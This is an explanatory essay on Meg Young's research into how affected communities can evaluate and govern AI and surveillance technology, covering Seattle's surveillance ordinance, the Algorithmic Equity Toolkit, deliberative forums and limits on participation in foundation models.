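# Meg Young on the public's role in evaluating and governing AI

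## Meg Young's work and whom she means by the public

Meg Young studies how the public can oversee artificial intelligence (AI) and surveillance technology. She argues that the people an automated system affects should help evaluate and shape it, whether or not they use it. This should begin with the people the system is most likely to harm. She also believes their participation must give them power over the outcome.

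Meg Young holds a PhD from the University of Washington in Seattle, according to her staff profile, Data & Society's *Meg Young*. She did postdoctoral research at Cornell Tech and held a fellowship in New York City's technology office before joining Data & Society, a US nonprofit research institute. There she directed the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, and she now leads AI Civics, a public education program that the institute launched in May 2026 (Data & Society, 2026). She also co-founded the Critical Platform Studies Group, a nonprofit that works with civil rights groups "to pursue algorithmic accountability through adversarial design", according to her contributor page, Tech Policy Press' *Meg Young*. Adversarial design means designing things to contest a system. Much of her research concerns digital rights in city government.

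City streets also offer a clear example of the distinction her work depends on, between a technology's users, the people it affects, and the general public. An automatic license-plate reader is a camera with software that turns each passing plate into text and compares it with a list of wanted vehicles. Its users are police officers. The people it affects are drivers, most of whom never see the screen and may not know the camera is there. The general public is wider than either group, since it includes people who never drive past the camera. Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023), an essay on why the institute took up participatory methods, gives policing technology as a case where the most affected people are often not the ones using the product. The institute observes that when companies do ask outsiders for their views, they mostly want to learn whether a product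 is easy to use, not whether it fits people's values, and for plate readers that would mean asking officers.

Researchers in Young's field call such a system sociotechnical because they count the people, institutions and rules around the camera as part of it. The system may do harm even when the camera reads every plate correctly, if the list is out of date, the city keeps the records for years, or officers act on a match without checking it.

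Participation, in the broad sense, means that people outside the organization that builds or runs a system have any part in designing, evaluating or governing it. In consultation, people give their views but others make the decision, as when a city holds a hearing on license plate readers, listens to drivers and then decides for itself. Residents would share in the decision if they could refuse the purchase or limit how long police keep the data.

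### The argument for starting with the most affected

*Participatory AI? Begin with the Most Affected People* (2025) gives Young's view of which public should take part. The essay followed a symposium on participatory AI that drew 250 people to Paris just before the AI Action Summit of February 2025. Young argues that the people closest to a system's risks know those risks best, and that their input leads to specific changes that protect everyone else as well. She picks these people out by identity, profession or socio-economic status, and the harms she has in mind are discrimination, lost work and "administrative violence", roughly the damage that agencies do through their own procedures. She values their input for what they know and what their knowledge can fix, and adds that it "will not (and does not claim to)" represent all people.

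The easiest step to defend is that people close to a harm know it well. The Social Science Research Council, another US nonprofit, likewise treats proximity to harm as a form of expertise. Data & Society points out that systems can hurt people even when they work as intended, which an engineer who measures only error rates would miss. But while a woman whose benefits stop knows how the loss affected her children and her ability to pay rent, she may have no way to tell whether the software, the data or a caseworker caused it. Somebody still has to find the cause, because affected people are better placed to report a harm than to diagnose it.

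Young's essay gives no example of public input leading to specific changes, but her institute has offered some. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* (2023), a policy brief by the legal scholar Michele Gilman, describes public benefits platforms whose privileged designers had people like themselves in mind. People who were older, had low incomes, spoke no English or lacked digital skills then struggled to get what they needed. Gilman argues that testing with users could have avoided these injustices. This is plausible, but it is a judgment about what would have happened. It also concerns people who used the platforms, so it tells us little about drivers and license plate readers. Data & Society's other example fits better. At the Invisible Institute, a journalism nonprofit in Chicago, community-driven labeling helped turn badly structured records of police violence into a resource for holding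 the police to account.

The argument depends most on the step from helping the few to helping everyone, which is also its least supported step. It holds when the most exposed people run into a fault that will later affect others. For example, a benefits form that an eighty-year-old can't complete will also stop plenty of tired forty-year-olds. It fails when a system allocates something scarce, because a change that helps one group leaves less for another.

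### Three traditions

People who work on participatory AI disagree about whether to start with the people most affected, and Young attributes this to their training. She distinguishes three traditions, which differ in who is invited to take part and what those people can decide.

Young works in the tradition of participatory action research, which comes from education, social work and urban planning, where she dates it to at least the 1970s. Researchers invite the people most directly affected by a policy or project to take part, usually through a community organization they have a long relationship with. Those people identify the problem to solve, and the method aims to shift decisions to them. Young acknowledges that it tends to produce small, custom-made systems and is hard to apply to commercial AI, which one company may run across innumerable communities at once.

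Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions worked with researchers to shape conditions inside factories. Its practitioners now mostly invite users to help decide how a product should work in a particular setting. Young's example is adapting a language model to another culture. She thinks the method has drifted from empowering workers toward improving products. This makes it suitable for technology companies, but it overlooks affected people who are not users and gives participants few chances to question the premise of the system. Police officers who helped design a license plate reader would get a better one, but drivers would still have no chance to ask whether their street needed it.

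The third tradition is deliberative democracy, a branch of political philosophy concerned with what makes a collective decision legitimate. In its best-known method, the citizens' assembly, organizers draw a random sample of the public, balanced by traits such as age and sex, and the members study a question, debate it and give a judgment. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned deliberative projects by the time Malkin and Alnemr's *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (2024) appeared. Young objects that the discussion often stays highly abstract, and that the opinions of people with little at stake may dilute the concerns of those with a lot.

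Her example is the series of community forums that Meta runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in particular a question about romance with chatbots. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) reported on the forum that discussed this question in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Over a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals on how chatbots should behave. They talked in small video groups moderated by software, questioned experts, and took a survey before and after. A control group of another 1,108 people took the surveys without deliberating.

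In every country, more than 70% of participants ended up favoring training chatbots to offer friendly companionship only. Around 37% would have let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots. Answers to another proposal support Young's complaint about abstraction. In Brazil, 78% favored the friendly-only rule, and 64% favored letting users interact with chatbots in any way they like within the law. At least two in five Brazilian participants must have favored both, but no chatbot can satisfy both. This vagueness results partly from Meta's policy of choosing topics broad enough to affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". Meta's own teams decide what to do with the findings, so the forums are consultative.

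It is harder to tell whether the sample diluted anyone's concerns, and a later scandal gives evidence for both answers. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children (Dawn, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, 2025). Meta called the passage an error, but Senator Markey complained in his *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* that the company changed it only after Reuters had made it public. Children were most at risk, and the forum included none because the polling firm YouGov recruited only adults, which supports Young's position. Yet the adults, who had no special stake in the matter, had backed a rule that would have protected the children if Meta had applied it. Their answer was good enough, but Meta didn't have to follow it.

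Deliberation can also address specific policies. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 exercise in which 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado considered the proposals in a single Colorado law on automated decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing. The abstraction Young objects to therefore came from the questions Meta chose. Her worry about dilution would still apply to the Colorado exercise, since a tenant rejected by a screening program would have had no more say than anyone else.

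### Who counts as most affected

Young's essay gives criteria for finding the most affected people but no procedure, so whoever applies the criteria gains a good deal of influence over the result. An earlier paper, *Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024), contrasts the "calculable" publics of commercial AI, groups that a company can count from its data, with the "self-identified" publics of community work, whose members recognize themselves as a group. This suggests that she would address the gap through the second approach, in which affected people come forward instead of being appointed.

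The idea goes back to the philosopher John Dewey, whom Farrell and Han (2025) follow in *AI and Democratic Publics*. For Dewey, a potential public consists of everyone whom a problem affects and who has a practical interest in dealing with it. It becomes an actual public when those people see the problem and act together. People affected by AI may not see the problem. Drivers who do not know about a camera cannot organize against it, and a tenant may never learn that software scored their application. Self-identification therefore favors people who are already informed and organized, unless someone first helps the others notice. Providing that help was one purpose of the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which Young and colleagues made for community groups.

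Affected people also disagree with one another. Farrell and Han retell a case from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, about the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys to transplant patients across the United States. The weight it gave to age or medical history could decide who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but later had to include patients and donor families. The groups held different ideas of fairness, and firsthand experience of the harm did not settle how to share it. They took a decade to reach a rough compromise that most could accept. The case is good evidence that affected groups can settle a real conflict when they meet repeatedly over years, but it does little to support Young's claim that their input protects everyone else, because a rule that gives a kidney to one patient denies it to another.

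Some harms affect no group more than another. If license plate cameras misread a few plates and police wrongly stop the drivers, those drivers are easy to identify as the most affected. But the same cameras record where everybody goes, a loss of privacy that is small for each person but adds up to a large one across the city. A method that starts with the people most affected will find the wrongful stops sooner than the loss of privacy.

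### The case for random assemblies

These difficulties are much of the case for choosing people at random. Organizers who draw lots cannot fill the panel with allies, and no group has to prove that it suffers most. The draw also reaches people who belong to no organization, and those who bear only a small share of the harm or would get only a small share of the benefit. Farrell and Han, who criticize the approach, say it also promises that a large and varied random group can pool what its members know while avoiding the polarization of ordinary politics. Legitimacy is another part of the case, and Davies and Tennison (2025), writing in *The Participatory Turn* after the same symposium as Young, argue that AI should not remake public services and workplaces without a legitimate mandate. They hold that members of the public make informed decisions when invited to, and they cite the People's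 Panel on AI, for which their organization, Connected by Data, brought together 11 randomly selected people alongside the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

Supporters of assemblies can share Young's starting point. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford CDDRL, which houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, bases deliberation on the right of people affected by a policy to discuss its contents and know the reasons for it. Supporters can then argue that if AI affects nearly everyone, a random sample of everyone is a sample of the affected. Young replies, in effect, that AI affects some people far more than others, and that giving everyone an equal chance of selection ignores this difference.

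Random selection can leave out most or all of the people a system endangers. Suppose a system seriously endangers one person in fifty. A random panel of 11 then has about an 80% chance of including none of them. A sample of 393 people, the size of the American one in Meta's 2023 forum, would include about eight. Meta's forums split into groups of 8 to 10, so roughly four groups in five would include no endangered person, and the eight would make up 2% of the answers in the final poll. Selection is also less even in practice. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people to get 1,545 participants, and 68% of the Americans who took part had at least some higher education. YouGov weighted the answers afterward to correct the percentages, but weighting cannot change who spoke in the groups.

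Organizers could recruit extra people from the endangered group, but they would then have to decide who belongs to it, a problem that drawing lots was supposed to remove.

Farrell and Han raise a different objection, that one-off assemblies treat citizens as disinterested reasoners and ignore the contest for power in which real groups form and bargain. They allow assemblies a secondary role, and Young's essay is compatible with that, since she asks the field to prioritize affected people, not to exclude everyone else. Her order of priority looks right for finding out what is wrong with a license plate reader, because drivers whom police have wrongly stopped will know things that a random panel would probably never hear. Whether the city should own plate readers at all is a harder question for her. She wants affected people to be able to challenge a system's premise as well as its details,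 but she has also said that they do not represent everyone, so she needs another reason for their answer to bind the whole city.

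## Evaluation by communities, from Seattle's surveillance law to AI Civics

Much of Young's work on how affected people can evaluate a technology began in Seattle. The city council had passed a law on surveillance in 2013, but it covered only equipment, and in 2016 the police department caused public concern by acquiring Geofeedia and Babel Street, two tools for monitoring social media. The council replaced the law the following year. Under Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 125376* (2017), a city department needs the council's approval before it acquires surveillance technology. The process runs as follows:

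1. City staff decide whether the technology counts as surveillance, meaning roughly that it tracks or analyzes identifiable people in a way likely to raise civil liberties concerns. The council receives a list of these decisions every quarter and can overrule them.
2. The department writes a surveillance impact report, which includes the rules it would follow in using the technology.
3. The department holds at least one community meeting, takes public comments and answers them in writing. The meetings should take place in the communities that the technology would affect.
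4. A working group of community representatives, which a later amendment added, assesses the likely effects on civil rights and on marginalized communities, as City of Seattle's *Surveillance Advisory Working Group* explains.
5. The council votes. If it approves, the department may use the technology only as the report describes, and any material change needs another ordinance.

The law exempts some cameras, including police body cameras and those on police vehicles. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2021) report in *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits* that the city also publishes a "Master List" of its surveillance technologies, so residents can at least find out what to ask about. The process is a form of consultation, because residents can speak and the working group can write, but only the council decides.

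City staff also overlooked algorithms when they carried out the law. Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied how the law was carried out and found that staff did not regard any technology on their list as algorithmic, although several used machine learning to read text or recognize faces. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Young and colleagues, 2019) restates this finding. The staff were thinking about privacy, and so about what data each device collected. Some license plate readers do not register which state issued a plate, so they can confuse an Arizona driver with a Pennsylvania driver whose plate has similar characters. A review of how long the police keep the data would not reveal this error.

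### The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit

Young, Katell and Krafft set out to fill this gap with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington, which had campaigned for the 2017 law. Two more civil rights groups joined them. Densho preserves the history of the incarceration of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and the Washington branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR) defends the rights of American Muslims. The work ran from March 2019 to March 2020.

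The researchers had planned a tool for government employees, but the ACLU persuaded them to write for community organizers, who could use it when the city invited public comment. Among the project's advisers, data scientists wanted the toolkit to explain machine learning concepts such as clustering and classification, but community members found such language overwhelming. The team also paid three panels of activists to criticize a draft. One panel worked on race and social justice, one on immigrants' rights, and one on behalf of formerly incarcerated people. In response, the team shortened the toolkit and devoted more of it to the harm algorithms do. The ACLU published it in May 2020. The team could not find money for translations, although the toolkit was meant partly for immigrants.

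The toolkit consists of four printed tools. One is a flowchart that uses yes-or-no questions to work out whether something is an automated decision system, which is software that makes or informs decisions about people. One question is whether the technology helps people make guesses, predictions or suggestions. The team kept the questions broad enough to catch some uses of Microsoft Excel. They also avoided asking whether a machine can "see", because people who look for humanlike machines tend to overlook ordinary ones.

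The system map shows how surveillance devices fill databases, how decision systems draw on those databases, and where companies, agencies and residents fit in. Residents use the worksheet to research a single technology. They write down separately what the vendor, the government and other sources say about it, then compare the advertised uses with possible misuses.

The questionnaire lists questions for officials and vendors. Some are about the mistakes a system makes, such as a license plate reader confusing plates from two states. Others are about the injustice a system can cause when it works as intended. If a reader correctly identifies every car with unpaid parking tickets, many of the drivers it finds will be people who couldn't afford to pay, and in the United States poverty is tied to race. A better camera would fix the confusion between states, but it would also find those drivers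 faster.

### Face recognition, question by question

Suppose a police department wants software that compares a suspect's photo with the department's booking photos and returns the most likely matches. Under the flowchart, this software counts as an automated decision system because it helps officers guess who someone is. A resident could bring the following questions from the questionnaire to the community meeting.

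*What evidence is there of independent testing, apart from the manufacturer's claims?* A useful answer would name the tester and give error rates by skin tone and sex, because researchers have found racial and gender bias in face recognition.

How well the system performs where the city uses it depends largely on the size of the database. Suppose the software wrongly flags one in every 10,000 photos it compares. A search of 200,000 booking photos would then produce an average of 20 wrong matches. A vendor who had tested it on 2,000 photos would have seen an average of one wrong match in every five searches, and could honestly report that errors were rare.

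The question *How do users learn to recognize and resolve errors?* matters because when 20 wrong matches appear on the screen, only an officer's judgment protects those 20 people.

*How has the city checked that the data does not reflect racial profiling?* This question would matter even if the software never made a mistake, because booking photos come from arrests. If the police arrest people in one neighborhood more readily, its residents will turn up in more searches.

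*Will the city reuse the data for another purpose, and what oversight would prevent that?* Officers took the booking photos to record arrests. The new software would let police search them in every later investigation, and perhaps use them to identify people at a protest.

Residents can ask these questions without access to the software, and they learn something useful if an official cannot answer. In the questionnaire, the team hints that the city may not need the technology in that case, but goes no further because it decided that community groups should reach their own positions. The partner groups also wanted tough questions that officials could answer, rather than ones that would "stump" them. That was probably wise for a public meeting, though it favors questions about how to run a system over whether to have it.

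### What the makers learned

Katell and colleagues (2020), in *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity*, drew three lessons from the project. Many useful interventions are not technical. Community organizations get more from local materials than from "scalable" ones meant to work anywhere. And talking about algorithmic bias suggests that better data would fix it, which can hide the question of whether anyone should use the technology at all.

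The toolkit's history supports the last two. The questionnaire includes little about privacy because Seattle already had privacy policies, so a town without them would have to put the privacy questions back. An early version of the toolkit included a web demonstration of face recognition, which compared ten celebrity photos with a database of 60 and gave different similarity scores for lighter and darker skin. The team worried that the demonstration would make accuracy look like the goal, when perfectly accurate surveillance does harm of its own. The four tools published in 2020 do not include it.

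A month after publication, the team tried the toolkit with community members and advocates who had not seen it before. In an hour-long Zoom session, with less than a minute of introduction to each tool, participants easily applied the tools to a pretrial risk score, the face recognition app Clearview AI and a COVID contact tracing app. Most found the questionnaire very useful, and two who were working on state legislation said it would inform their advocacy. The session tested usability and did not measure any effect on policy.

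Katell and colleagues (2019) also worried that well-organized groups could use a technology review process like theirs to stop whatever they dislike. Environmental reviews began with good intentions, but wealthy residents learned to use them to block building, including affordable housing. To prevent this, the team tentatively proposed an independent review of benefits as well as risks.

### What Seattle did with the advice

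So far, though, Seattle's problem has been that the organized groups have rarely stopped anything. In February 2023 the council unanimously approved six police technologies under the ordinance. Oron (2023) reports in *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* that community members complained the council had not taken up the recommendations of advocates or of its own working group.

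A sharper conflict came in 2024, when the city considered a police pilot of closed-circuit cameras, gunshot detection and a real-time crime center. Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025) describes the center as a single live map of emergency calls, officers' locations, license plate reads and camera feeds. Most of the working group opposed any pilot of the cameras or the crime center. According to The Urbanist, a local news site, the city's civil rights office warned that parts of the plan could worsen racial disparities. The office also said existing research did not show such systems to be effective against gun violence or human trafficking, the problems the pilot was supposed to address. Gunshot detection was dropped, but the council approved the cameras and the crime center in October 2024.

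The council did require itself to evaluate the pilot's effectiveness and results, according to Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025). Yet in September 2025 it voted 7–2 to expand the program before the city had collected any evaluation data. Hacks & Wonks' *Seattle Moves Forward with Surveillance Expansion Despite Lack of Pilot Data* pointed this out ahead of the vote. The ACLU of Washington, the toolkit's main partner, was among the opponents. Councilmember Bob Kettle, who sponsored the bills, denied that community members were overwhelmingly against expansion, and the audience laughed at him. His denial was partly fair, since people who come to a council meeting are not a random sample of the city, but it did not answer the working group's objection, which did not depend on how many people opposed expansion.

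Katie Wilson, who had campaigned against surveillance, then became mayor and in March 2026 paused most of the camera expansion, citing the risk that federal agencies would misuse the data. The city also suspended its license plate readers to comply with a new state law. In the fall two city watchdogs, the auditor and the inspector general, reported that the crime center had been streaming traffic cameras without authorization, as Sundberg (2026) describes in *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities*.

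Wilson had meanwhile asked New York University's Policing Project for a separate audit, and after reading it she let the expansion go ahead on November 10, 2026. *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* (Sundberg, 2026) notes that this audit covered neither cybersecurity nor the license plate readers. The Policing Project also prefers regulating police technology to banning it, so it was unlikely to repeat the working group's advice. The city would spend the next several months on the audit's recommendations, including those on how long the police may keep video and who may see it, according to KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026).

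In mid-November, the council was considering a budget amendment from Councilmember Alexis Mercedes Rinck that would withhold up to $400,000 until the city met three conditions, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle residents express concerns over CCTV rollout* (2026). Analysts would have to give a case number or other justification before viewing the cameras, the same rule would apply to license plate data, and the city would need criteria for connecting private cameras. These conditions are close to the toolkit's question about oversight but far from what the working group had asked for. Rinck had called an earlier set of safeguards, passed in the spring, "an important step, but not a major win", according to South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle City Council Passes Bills Limiting Immigration Inquiries Surveillance Use* (2026).

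The community's evaluation of the police cameras was not binding. An election, a state law and fear of the federal government did more to slow surveillance than the working group's report. The ordinance still helped by forcing the council to vote in public. It also lets departments use a technology only as the council approved it, which gave the watchdogs a standard for judging how the traffic cameras were used. The law has worked better for catching the police when they exceed their permission than for giving residents a say in whether the police get that permission.

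### Do lay evaluators know enough?

Residents cannot inspect a vendor's code, and someone who has just learned to use a flowchart will not catch a subtle statistical error, so a skeptic might think the council was right not to defer to them. Krafft and colleagues accept that no single group knows enough, and argue that evaluation has to combine the expertise of civil rights lawyers, technologists and people whom surveillance has targeted. They carried drafts of the toolkit back and forth between these groups, who confused one another at first, until they reached an understanding that all of them could share. The team expected that doing this fully with any one community would take many years.

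This answers the complaint about skill better than the complaint about access. A lawyer, an engineer and a resident working together still can't see what a vendor refuses to show them, and in Seattle it was official watchdogs who reported on the traffic cameras. But outsiders found things too. According to Sundberg's October article, a local news outlet reported on a police camera on a Capitol Hill roof that was missing from the official count, and an activist group reported another apparent installation on a police station. Noticing a camera on a building takes no technical training. The professional staff who ran the city's reviews, meanwhile, had overlooked every algorithm on their list. The objection is therefore a reason to give community evaluators a technical adviser and an auditor's right to see records, rather than to leave them out.

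Generative AI is harder to evaluate. The toolkit suits a system that a city buys for a stated purpose, but a general chatbot has no single purpose to hold an official to, and its maker can change the model after it is tested. Asking the public about chatbots in general, as Meta's forum did, does not reveal what rules a company applies. People can answer the toolkit's questions when a chatbot has a particular use. For example, parents can ask what a school's homework tutor is for, who tested it with children the same age as the students, and what happens to the transcripts.

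### AI Civics

Young has since continued this work at Data & Society, where in 2024 she and Iretiolu Akinrinade organized nine seminars in which researchers compared participatory methods, with cases ranging from legal AI to humanitarian aid. Data & Society's *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability*, which lists the seminars, warns that institutions may ignore public input, as Seattle's working group experienced, or use it "as a permission structure to justify bad outcomes".

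Young now leads AI Civics, a program that focuses on teaching people where they can intervene rather than on evaluating single systems. According to Data & Society (2026), the program has $2 million to spend over two years from Humanity AI, a coalition of philanthropies, and its first partner is the Digital Public Library of America, which works with libraries across the country. The institute plans to approach labor organizations, faith groups and schools next.

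An unsigned Data & Society essay, *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026), contrasts the program with "AI literacy", the training in how to use AI that employers and the federal government promote. The institute objects that AI literacy has no agreed definition, and that promoting it means blaming workers for job losses caused by the economy. It would rather teach people about three ways to influence AI that some communities already use: workers bargain over AI in their contracts, activists press local authorities over permits for data centers, and students and parents push schools to change what they buy.

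The contrast is real but can be overstated. A parent who doesn't know that a tutoring program makes predictions about children won't think to question its purchase, and the toolkit's makers had described their project as a chance to build tools for "algorithmic literacy". The institute allows for this by offering its workshops and webinars as a complement to literacy training.

The three levers also differ in strength. A union that wins a contract clause on AI can enforce it. In permitting and school purchasing, officials decide after hearing from the public, roughly as they have in Seattle since 2017. Residents there knew the process well and had the ACLU's support, but they still lost most of the votes. Civic education can bring more people to such hearings, and perhaps bring them earlier, but it cannot oblige officials to agree with them.

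The program also has to reconcile its national ambitions with the 2020 lesson about local materials, so it writes each curriculum with a partner for a particular place, then releases it for others to adapt. The New York Public Library was due to host a panel on AI Civics on November 6, 2026, with Young among the speakers, according to ISOC Live's *How AI Civics Can Build Public Power Over Tech* (2026). Attendance at such events will be weak evidence that the program works. Stronger evidence would be a contract clause, a refused permit or a canceled purchase that people won using what they had learned.

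## What gives participation real power, and whether it can scale

People outside an organization have power over its AI system when they can decide what problem it should solve, change its design, refuse it, or enforce a remedy for the harm it does. A right to speak is not enough; Seattle's working group, for example, could write a critical report, but the council could lawfully ignore it.

In 1969 the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation on a ladder that researchers still use. On the lowest rungs, as Maas and Moreno Inglés explain in *Beyond Participatory AI* (2024), authorities educate or manipulate people into supporting a decision. The middle rungs are tokenism, where authorities consult people but give their answers little weight. Citizen power begins near the top, where people share decisions with the authorities, hold authority delegated to them, or control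 the process entirely.

The ladder measures how much say people have, but not what they have a say over. For example, residents could have full control over a camera's color but no power over anything else about it.

*Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Work includes sorting photos to prove to a website that one is human. People who do this have helped train image recognition, usually without knowing it or getting paid. Consultation means short projects, such as a workshop, after which the designers move on. Justice requires long partnerships that give communities more control and a way to seek redress.

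They also warn against participation-washing, using a process to make a decision look legitimate without letting participants change it. For example, when a city requires a workshop before it grants a building permit, experts may hold the workshop and then disregard it. Data & Society cites a related warning from the writer Alex Ahmed that symbolic power can defuse dissent and organizing. If so, bad participation can be worse than none, because residents who attend workshops have less time to oppose the project.

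### What participants decide in practice

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI. They placed the projects on a scale with four modes, which would look like this for license plate readers:

- *Consult*: residents state preferences, perhaps by ranking three limits on how long police keep the data.
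- *Include*: residents debate options that the city has already drafted.
- *Collaborate*: residents help to draft the options.
- *Own*: residents decide how to make the decision, and then make it.

Most of the projects only consulted people. All 80 let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, for example by choosing the score at which it flags someone. Eight involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 cases, and only three projects kept community members involved from beginning to end.

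None of the projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly because of how Delgado and colleagues chose their papers, since a community that refuses an AI system rarely appears in a paper about designing one. But when they interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, they also found that participants could often discuss only how to deploy AI, not whether to. The interviewees blamed short deadlines, company performance targets and the pressure on academics to publish quickly. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Two hours is better than nothing if it fixes a confusing screen, but not if the organization then presents it as the community's consent.

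In a newer count, *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) cataloged 131 projects and found participation in defining the problem in 85 of them and in governance in 72. He labeled 39 projects community-led and only six public consultation. These figures are much more encouraging than those of Delgado and colleagues, but they don't show that practice improved after 2023, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. That rule excludes much of what Delgado and colleagues counted. Mushkani also cautions that the catalog is not a census.

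The two counts do give similar figures for participants' involvement in the model itself. Participants had a say in the model in 10% of the earlier projects. In Mushkani's catalog, they took part in model development in 7% and in model training in 12%.

### The participatory ceiling

The core matters more when a single model serves thousands of purposes. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that others adapt to many specific uses. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) applied the same four modes to the ways outsiders could influence these models. Young was one of the paper's three joint lead authors.

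They gave their lowest rating to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots. Workers compare two answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well on that model. This is consultation in every respect, because workers can say that one answer is better than another but not that the chatbot should avoid the subject.

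Red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, falls between "consult" and "include". The experts may discuss their findings with the developer for weeks, but the developer decides what to fix.

Anthropic went further by experimenting with a public constitution, a list of written principles that a company uses to train a model. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 US adults voted on possible rules for a chatbot or added their own, and the company kept the rules that drew wide agreement. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compares a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's own.

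Suresh and colleagues rated the experiment as "include" for its goal and its choice of participants, since it aimed to reflect the values of a representative sample. They rated it as "consult" for what was at stake, because participants had no say in whether Anthropic built the model, what other data it was trained on or what anyone used it for.

They also criticized Anthropic for dropping contested principles, such as whether a model should put individual or collective good first. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises almost the opposite problem, that the majority's principles would govern the model even for users who reject them. Anthropic could not easily have met both complaints, because keeping only the rules that nearly everyone accepts leaves fewer dissenters but removes the questions on which people most need a say.

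Suresh and colleagues inferred from these ratings that there is a participatory ceiling, a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model meant for nearly every use. The first reason they give is that the companies that control the models have little incentive to share that control, since they answer to shareholders and often bear no legal liability for what others do with their products. The second is that participation draws on local knowledge, which is hard to apply to a universal model. A high school teacher can say a great deal about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but her experience helps much less if a company asks whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions".

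Moats and Ganguly reached a similar view in *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a study of the ten teams that OpenAI funded in 2023 to design ways for the public to shape AI. The program rested on largely unstated assumptions that participation must work at scale, concern a single model and end in abstract principles that people agree on. Moats and Ganguly would rather ask specific communities which concrete problems to fix, and give them a stake such as ownership of the data.

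The low ratings alone do not show the limit of what companies could offer, because they record only what companies had offered by early 2024. The argument from local knowledge is better, but it does not apply to every rule. Nobody needed local knowledge to see that Meta's chatbots should not hold sensual conversations with children. A parents' organization with a veto over that one rule would have had real power over a product used everywhere.

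### Building a layer in between

Suresh and colleagues propose to get around the ceiling by adding places where communities can have more power. They describe three layers. The *foundation* is the general model. The *subfloor* above it consists of shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as health care, preferably controlled by nonprofits, unions or local governments. The *surface* is a particular tool in a particular place.

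One of their three hypothetical cases concerns software that listens to a medical appointment, transcribes it and drafts the doctor's notes. The software has to cope with many accents and dialects without losing medical details. Patients must also be able to keep it out of the exam room. The case would run roughly like this:

1. Patient organizations collect recordings with the communities they serve. One might gather African American speech, and another the accents and idioms of Asian American immigrants.
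2. Each organization names the harm it fears most. The first might choose Black maternal health and ask Black midwives what the tests should look for. The second might choose mental health.
3. The organizations pool their recordings, adapt a shared speech model to them, and keep testing it for both harms.
4. Patients and staff at each clinic use the results to discuss whether they want the tool at all. If they do, they add checks for their own patients.

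Pooling recordings in the third step lets clinics detect errors that a single clinic could easily miss. Suppose the software garbles drug names for one in 20 speakers of some dialect. A clinic that tests it on ten of those speakers has a 60% chance of seeing no errors. If 50 clinics pool their recordings, they can test 500 speakers and should find about 25 errors.

In principle, patients would gain three of the four powers. They would set the problem by choosing which harms to test for, change the design through their data, and refuse the tool at the clinic. The power to refuse is the least secure, because a hospital normally decides what software it buys, and the plan does not require it to accept its patients' decision.

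Patients would gain little power to enforce a remedy. If the software omits a symptom and a patient comes to harm, the hospital, the patient organizations and the model's developer could each blame the others. Suresh and colleagues admit that their layers spread responsibility, a problem scholars have not resolved, and compare it to that of an app store and the apps it sells. They also acknowledge that a very large subfloor could become as centralized as the company beneath it, and that the work would fall on people who may already have too little time and money.

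### Whether investment can raise the ceiling

*Participation versus scale*, which Young wrote with different co-authors two months earlier, was more hopeful. It describes three tensions between commercial AI and community work. Companies develop systems centrally, whereas community projects spread development across many places. Companies count the people in their publics, but people identify themselves as members of community publics. Companies also tend to value public input as a means to other ends, while the participatory tradition values it for its own sake.

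They call these tensions "not irresolvable but contingent". They argue that commercial AI spread because companies invested heavily in the infrastructure to extend it from one setting to another. Participation could spread too if somebody invested in it. The lack of money to translate the Seattle toolkit is a small example of this missing investment.

This seems to conflict with Suresh and colleagues, who call it "intractable" for affected communities to meaningfully shape a universal model. Young co-wrote both papers within months of each other, and in her 2025 essay she again described the tensions as "not irresoluble".

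The two claims are compatible if they are about different things. The "intractable" claim is about how much power each community has over one model that serves everybody. Two communities that want opposite defaults cannot both get them, however much anyone spends on meetings. The "contingent" claim is about how many places communities have to exercise power, and money can increase that number. The subfloor is the kind of infrastructure that *Participation versus scale* calls for.

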